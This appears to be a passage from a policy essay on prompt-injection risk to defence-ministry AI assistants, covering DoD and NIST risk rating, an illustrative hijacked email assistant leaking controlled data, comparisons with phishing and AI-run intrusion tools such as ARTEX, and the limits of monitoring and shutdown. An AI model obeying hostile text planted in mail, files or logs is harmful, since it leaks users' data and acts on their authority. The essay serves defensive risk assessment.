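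The Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), published in July 2025, explains how to apply this process to AI. It covers any AI system that the department operates or that a contractor operates for it, including GenAI.mil, which opened five months later. A system's owner may adapt the list of controls but has to document each departure for the authorising official. Any resulting unmitigated risk goes into a plan of action and stays there until somebody closes it.

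Prompt injection fits poorly in a plan of action, which suits problems with a fix and a date, such as a missing software update. Nobody knows when, or whether, developers will build an LLM that reliably separates instructions from data. The owner can close items around the model, such as a gap in an image filter, but the underlying weakness could stay on the plan for the life of the system. David C wants the people who own the risk to know this before they accept it. He warns them that no product or appliance fully removes the risk, and tells them to beware of any vendor who claims to "stop" prompt injection.

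DoD lets each of its organisations set its own risk tolerance, as long as it doesn't accept "unmanageable risks". Two commands could therefore read the same test results for the same assistant and reach opposite decisions. Something similar had already happened when the Army blocked the Air Force's chatbot, NIPRGPT, from its networks.

The guide rests on a general legal duty under the Federal Information Security Management Act, which requires the head of each defence component to protect the systems it uses, including any that a contractor runs for it, such as a vendor's AI assistant. The guide adds no new policy. DoD describes it as guidance and best practices, and lets the people responsible for each system select appropriate and feasible measures. The guide's list of threats relies heavily on ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the research organisation MITRE,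 which has an entry for prompt injection.

The evidence the assessor should then ask for is less settled. In an undated playbook on prompt engineering, DoD recommends that owners include evidence of the model's behaviour in the package they submit for authorisation, and keep watching for adversarial behaviour afterwards. For prompt injection, useful evidence would come from adaptive attacks on the product itself, with its own standing instructions, tools and filters. A vendor's figures for the commercial edition can't replace such a test, because attack success rates vary so much with the setting.

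DoD also recommends that owners review a system's outputs at least every time it comes up for re-authorisation, in case the system now belongs in a higher category. This applies to the assistant that combines unclassified items into something Secret. But an assistant can do that on any working day, and owners who rely on periodic reviews would find out long afterwards.

### One email assistant, rated twice

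The usual method for rating such risks comes from NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30). Assessors describe a specific threat event and estimate how likely an adversary is to attempt it, given the adversary's capability, intent and choice of targets. They then estimate how likely the attempt is to cause harm, given the system's weaknesses and safeguards, and combine the two estimates into an overall likelihood. They rate likelihood and impact separately, each on a five-level scale from Very Low to Very High. In Rolling Thunder Security's summary of the likelihood scale, Very High means the event is almost certain.

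The following ratings are illustrative and describe no real product. In this example, a foreign intelligence service sends hostile emails to 400 officials at a defence agency, varying the wording so that they don't all work or fail together. Each official has an assistant that reads incoming mail and can search files containing controlled unclassified information (CUI). The read-only version can only answer its user, and software blocks outside links and images in the answer. The other version can also send mail without the user's approval. Each hostile email has a 0.5% chance of hijacking the assistant that reads it, which is within the range testers have reported for recent models.

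If the assistant can send mail, a hijack does harm immediately. The chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-0.005)^{400} \approx 87\%$$

A hijacked read-only assistant can only distort its answer, and the official may notice or may never act on it. If one distorted answer in four leads to a bad decision, the chance of harm per email falls to 0.125%, and the chance of at least one bad decision is

$$1-(1-0.00125)^{400} \approx 39\%$$

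| | Read-only | Able to send mail |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of an attempt | Assumed | Assumed |
| Likelihood that the attempt causes harm | Moderate (39%) | High (87%) |
| Impact | Moderate | High |
| Risk (illustrative) | Moderate | High |

The impact ratings differ because some effects are easier to contain than others. A distorted summary misleads one official, and anyone can still check the original document, but controlled unclassified information (CUI) sent out by email cannot be recovered. An assistant that sends email can also pass the hostile instruction on to colleagues, whose assistants will read it. NIST tells assessors to consider whether the effects of an event stay contained or spread.

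The read-only version gets the lower rating only if it matches its full description. If outside links and images aren't blocked, a leak like EchoLeak becomes possible and the impact rises to High, even though the assistant can't send mail.

A better model would also change the likelihood ratings. At a tenth of the assumed success rate, the two chances of harm would be about 18% and 5%. But the impact ratings would stay the same, because a successful hijack would still reach the same files and tools. To reduce the impact, an agency has to change what the assistant can do.

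The assumption that somebody will attempt an injection is the weakest part of the assessment. The Center for Internet Security based its warning to state and local governments partly on attackers' intent to target generative AI. But no injection against a defence user has been publicly confirmed, so an assessor who relied on past incidents might rate the likelihood of an attempt as Low.

NIST lets each organisation choose how to combine a Low likelihood of an attempt with a High likelihood of harm, as long as it states its rule. It may use the higher value, the lower value, only the likelihood of an attempt, only the likelihood of harm, or a weighted average. Taking the lower value would make the overall likelihood Low for both versions of the assistant, whether or not it can send mail. The table above uses only the likelihood of harm, which assumes that adversaries will attempt whatever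 could work. That may exaggerate the risk while easier methods are available, but it is the more sensible rule for a defence ministry, because a lack of reported attacks by intelligence services is poor evidence that there are none.

### Older methods of attack

The next table compares prompt injection with five other threats. The entries are general judgements, and individual attacks will differ.

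| Threat | Access needed | Skill needed | Does a patch cure it? | Traceability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A way to get text to the assistant | Low to try, higher against the best models | It closes one way out, not the cause | Poor: actions look like the user's work | Whatever the assistant can read or do, possibly on many assistants at once |
| Phishing | An email address | Low | No, but stronger logins help | Fair: message, fake site and login leave records | One account at a time, and what it opens |
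| SQL injection | A website with a careless query | Low to moderate | Yes | Good, if the server keeps its logs | One database, sometimes its server |
| Human insider | A job, often a clearance | Low | No | Fair: a named person used a named account | What that person can open |
| Supply-chain compromise | Control of a supplier or its software | Usually high | Yes, once someone finds it | Poor before discovery, better after | Every customer of the supplier |
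| AI-run intrusion | An exposed system or stolen password | Now minimal | Yes, for the flaw it used | Noisy, but very fast | Many organisations at once |

Among conventional cyber threats, phishing is the most similar to prompt injection by email. Both are cheap, but phishing deceives a person rather than an AI assistant. Phishing-resistant logins, which CISA recommends, stop an outsider from using a stolen password. They don't stop injection, because the assistant works with the access of an official who has already logged in. Training officials to report strange emails also helps less, because an assistant may read an email that its user never opens.

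Deceiving people by email is still very profitable. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center lists losses of $3 billion in 2025 from business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. This fraud can succeed without any software flaw. If agencies let AI agents read invoices and approve payments, the same criminals could try to deceive those agents as well as staff.

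A supply-chain compromise can have a similar reach to an injection against a department whose staff all use one model. The FBI reports that one such compromise, which affected customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, gave attackers access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants (the separate accounts of client organisations). Getting inside a supplier usually takes much more work than emailing an injection. But attackers who succeed may be able to run their own software on the victims' systems, while an injected assistant can use only the tools and data it already has.

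Prompt injection compares worst with conventional cyber threats on patching and traceability. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak closed a route through which data could leak, but it didn't enable the model to distinguish a user's instructions from an attacker's. Attacks are hard to trace because investigators would have to know that one had happened and then find the hostile email among thousands, though it may still be in the official's inbox with a sender's address.

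### Intrusions run by AI

AI is also changing conventional attacks, and officials sometimes discuss this together with prompt injection. An agentic offensive framework is software in which LLM agents carry out the stages of a break-in, from looking for weaknesses to copying out data. On 30 November 2026, CISA reported that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) stresses that these tools use known techniques against known kinds of vulnerability. Attackers can now work faster and attack more organisations.

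The FBI's advisory *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) describes one of these tools. A developer published ARTEX in July 2026, saying it was for authorised security tests. By August, criminals and other attackers were using it against industries that included government and defence. Its user gives it a goal in ordinary language. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and attackers with little technical knowledge could run several intrusions at once. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies remained available, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet.

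In these intrusions the attacker operates the AI from the start, so does not have to deceive it about whose instructions to follow. The victim need not use AI at all, whereas prompt injection works only if the victim has an AI assistant that reads the attacker's text.

ARTEX is also much easier to notice than an injected assistant. The FBI describes its traffic as forensically noisy, and CISA advises defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity. The difficulty is reacting in time. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says that an alert may take seconds but deciding to shut down a working system can still take an hour. Defenders may have weeks to respond to an injected assistant but receive no alert that it has been compromised.

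On the current public record, AI-run intrusion is a more urgent problem than prompt injection. CISA has confirmed incidents at federal agencies, but *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA would not say how many. An agency with money for only one programme should probably spend it on removing exposed systems from the internet, installing updates and strengthening logins. Some of CISA's other measures protect against both threats. Least privilege limits what an intruder or a hijacked assistant can do, and checks on outgoing traffic may catch either one sending data to an unfamiliar address.

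### The Virginia exercise

The September 2025 exercise in which an AI attacker beat human defenders also tested AI-run intrusion. The Virginia National Guard held it with power utilities and other essential services, because the loss of those services could disrupt military preparations. According to Andre Slonopas in Marine Corps Times, the defenders watched the attacker scan their networks, create fake usernames to get in and run commands that defeated their systems.

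Slonopas concluded that people can't keep up with an AI attacker, whether it uses prompt injection, impersonation or brute force. That may be right about impersonation and brute force, but prompt injection doesn't depend on speed. A hostile paragraph can sit in a shared folder for months until an official asks a question that leads the assistant to read it. The exercise, as he described it, included no assistant that read hostile documents for the defenders. It is therefore better evidence for the warnings that CISA and the FBI issued 14 months later than for his claim about prompt injection, though it is still one participant's account, without published scores.

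Slonopas's remedy is cheaper defensive AI, which could add to the risk of injection. He estimates that a licence costing perhaps $30,000 could let one person at a water utility do the work of about 40. If the product uses an LLM to read network logs, an intruder can write text into those logs, as Pandey and Bhujang did in their experiment. The utility may still be right to buy it, because it can't hire 39 more people. But the product would be safer if it could raise alerts but not dismiss them.

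To test prompt injection, organisers could put hostile documents in participants' inboxes and shared folders before an exercise, then let staff use their assistants normally. Afterwards they would count the distorted summaries, the leaks and the attacks that anyone noticed. They could also estimate how often officials detect an attack. Nobody has published such an estimate, and it can't be calculated from the incident record.

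### A spy in the ranks

Liav Caspi's comparison of an injected assistant to "a spy in your ranks" is right about access, because both use valid accounts to open files that those accounts may open. The Five Eyes agencies make the same comparison in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, which warns that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider threat while it appears to work normally. Armed forces limit spies by restricting people to what they need to know and requiring a second person for dangerous actions, and both measures also work on software.

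Other protections against spies have no equivalent for AI assistants. Armed forces vet recruits, watch for unexplained wealth and threaten traitors with prison, but an assistant has no past to vet and can't be deterred. It may also follow a hostile instruction in one email and handle the next correctly, whereas a recruited officer has changed sides.

Prompt injection can also reach more targets than recruitment. One hostile text may work on many assistants that share a model, whereas each spy must be recruited separately, which takes months and puts the recruiter at risk. In other ways, the assistant is a poorer spy than a person. A human insider can memorise a plan on a closed network and walk out with it, so Caspi's picture of an insider confined to one room suits software better than people. A spy also knows what the foreign service wants and can adapt to unexpected events, while an injected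 assistant has only the attacker's text to go on, unless the attacker can send more.

An AI assistant vulnerable to prompt injection is closer to an obliging clerk who carries out any note left in his in-tray than to a spy. The clerk isn't disloyal, and replacing him won't help if every replacement behaves the same way, so his employer has to decide which keys he may hold. This is the confused deputy problem again, and it leads to David C's advice about limiting privileges. Comparing the assistant to a spy could send security staff looking for a traitor instead.

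### Whether to use an LLM at all

David C, writing for the NCSC, says an LLM may be the wrong choice where the remaining risk is intolerable. This is the strictest position that any security agency has published. Under the illustrative ratings, an authorising official who can't accept a High risk should remove the permission to send mail or refuse to authorise the system.

David C supports this with a forecast based on the history of SQL injection. Researchers first described the attack in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when SQL was a core part of many websites but few had protections. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and he writes that SQL injection is now rare in websites. He fears "a similar wave of breaches" if developers put generative AI into most applications without designing for prompt injection.

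The lack of a wave of prompt injection attacks to date is less reassuring because SQL injection took more than a decade to peak after it was first described, and prompt injection was named only in 2022. Governments have adopted the technology faster this time, so a wave might also come sooner.

The comparison with SQL injection is a less reliable guide to how a wave of prompt injection breaches would develop. Millions of websites had their own faulty queries, and each owner had to repair them. A few companies supply most AI assistants, and Microsoft can close a leak for all its customers overnight by changing its own servers. That should limit the damage from any one flaw. But SQL injection declined because programmers had a complete fix and gradually adopted it. Without one, prompt injection breaches might not decline in the same way. Even SQL injection hasn't disappeared. The FBI lists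 it among the ways that ARTEX's agents got into systems in 2026.

Refusing to use an LLM is also risky, because staff may turn to a public one, as CISA's acting director did with sensitive files in 2025. An accredited portal such as GenAI.mil works well against that kind of leak because the files stay in an environment approved for them, but it does little about hidden instructions in the files. The NCSC's rule applies to particular uses of an LLM, so an agency can give staff an approved assistant for drafting and still refuse to connect it to their mail.

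Michael Aaron Cody, an independent writer on defence policy, thinks that even an approved tool weakens security over time. In *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, he argues that people disclose more to a conversational system than to a form, and that daily use will make them careless. He doesn't believe training can prevent this. The article is an opinion piece that reports no leak from GenAI.mil and doesn't discuss prompt injection. But such disclosure would make an injection worse, because a hijacked assistant can expose whatever its user has told it.

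### Low-risk tasks only

The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to manage AI security within their existing frameworks, including identity checks, monitoring and incident response, rather than as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems are IT systems, which run on ordinary computers and networks and face many of the same threats. The agencies concede that rules designed for people don't always suit agents, and that tools and standards for securing agents are immature. These gaps help explain why the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or whether the organisation could stop doing it.

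CISA, which co-wrote the guidance, put this more gently when announcing it. According to HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*, CISA advised organisations to "begin with" low-risk and non-sensitive uses, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, affirmed the agency's support for adopting AI. "Begin with" leaves room to move on to other uses, whereas the guidance itself says "only", although the agencies expect to revise their approach as the technology matures.

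The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy memorandum judged moving too slowly to be riskier than imperfect alignment, and the department wants an "AI-first" force. If an adversary's staff plan faster with AI, a force that waits until prompt injection is solved may lose an advantage it can't recover, and a risk assessment that counts only cyberattacks will leave that loss out. This argument supports quickly adopting tools whose benefits are large compared with their risks, but it doesn't explain why an agent needs a particular permission.

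Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also said at a Washington Post event in June that AI companies bear responsibility for what they release (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He was talking about the "weaponization potential" of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which he classed as cyber weapons, and not about the hijacking of the Pentagon's own assistants. His principle would be only partly right for prompt injection, because only a developer can train a model such as Gemini to resist hostile text, but the Pentagon decides which files the model can search, which tools it can use and who approves its actions.

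The Pentagon's NSA helped write the Five Eyes advice, so the department's practice should be a fair test of it. The advice concerns agents, so it may not apply to much of GenAI.mil, where many users only ask questions and read the answers. But staff also build agents on the portal, which accepts controlled unclassified information (CUI). That information is sensitive by definition, so an agent that acts on it doesn't fit the advice, even if its task is routine.

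Agent Network doesn't fit the guidance at all, because supporting battle management and targeting is not a low-risk, non-sensitive task. The department isn't breaking a rule, since the guidance is advisory and DoD organisations set their own risk tolerance. The NSA must also have known about such plans, because the guidance opens with the observation that agents increasingly support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence. The department could reconcile Agent Network with the guidance by publishing the reasons for its exception: which actions the agents can take, what attacks they withstood in tests and who accepted the remaining risk. Some of that would have to stay classified, but the department could still name the authorising office and the kinds of test it used.

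### Using agents widely, with monitoring

Abu Dhabi's government plans to use AI throughout its work and describes the danger in much the same terms as the Five Eyes agencies. Najyb Al Maskari, who directs government cybersecurity operations at the emirate's Department of Government Enablement, said in October 2026 that his biggest worry was an attacker who manipulates a system into taking an action that looks authorised. His examples in Khaleej Times' *AI agents could be tricked into accessing sensitive UAE government data* (2026) were handing over financial records and transferring money.

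His answer is "defence in depth" across more than 50 government entities, with auditing, model monitoring, guardrails and the ability to shut models down. He objects most to agents that organisations build and then leave running unsupervised. Najwa Aaraj, who heads the emirate's Technology Innovation Institute, went further at a conference the week before and said an agent nobody can monitor in real time is effectively malware.

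The emphasis on watching agents after deployment makes sense, because testing before launch can't cover every hostile document. But monitoring is likely to miss an action that looks authorised, and shutting down an agent won't stop a payment it has already made. Abu Dhabi would have to rely mainly on its guardrails, which could, for instance, block any payment to an account that nobody has verified by telephone. Al Maskari mentioned limits of this general kind but gave no details.

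His main disagreement with the Five Eyes agencies is over confining agents to low-risk tasks, which they proposed and he did not. Both recommend logs, oversight and restricted permissions. The Five Eyes agencies doubt that these safeguards are good enough yet for sensitive work, but Abu Dhabi is relying on them for a whole government. A year of results from its 50 entities, including successful attacks, would be better evidence of whether the safeguards are adequate than anything either side has published.
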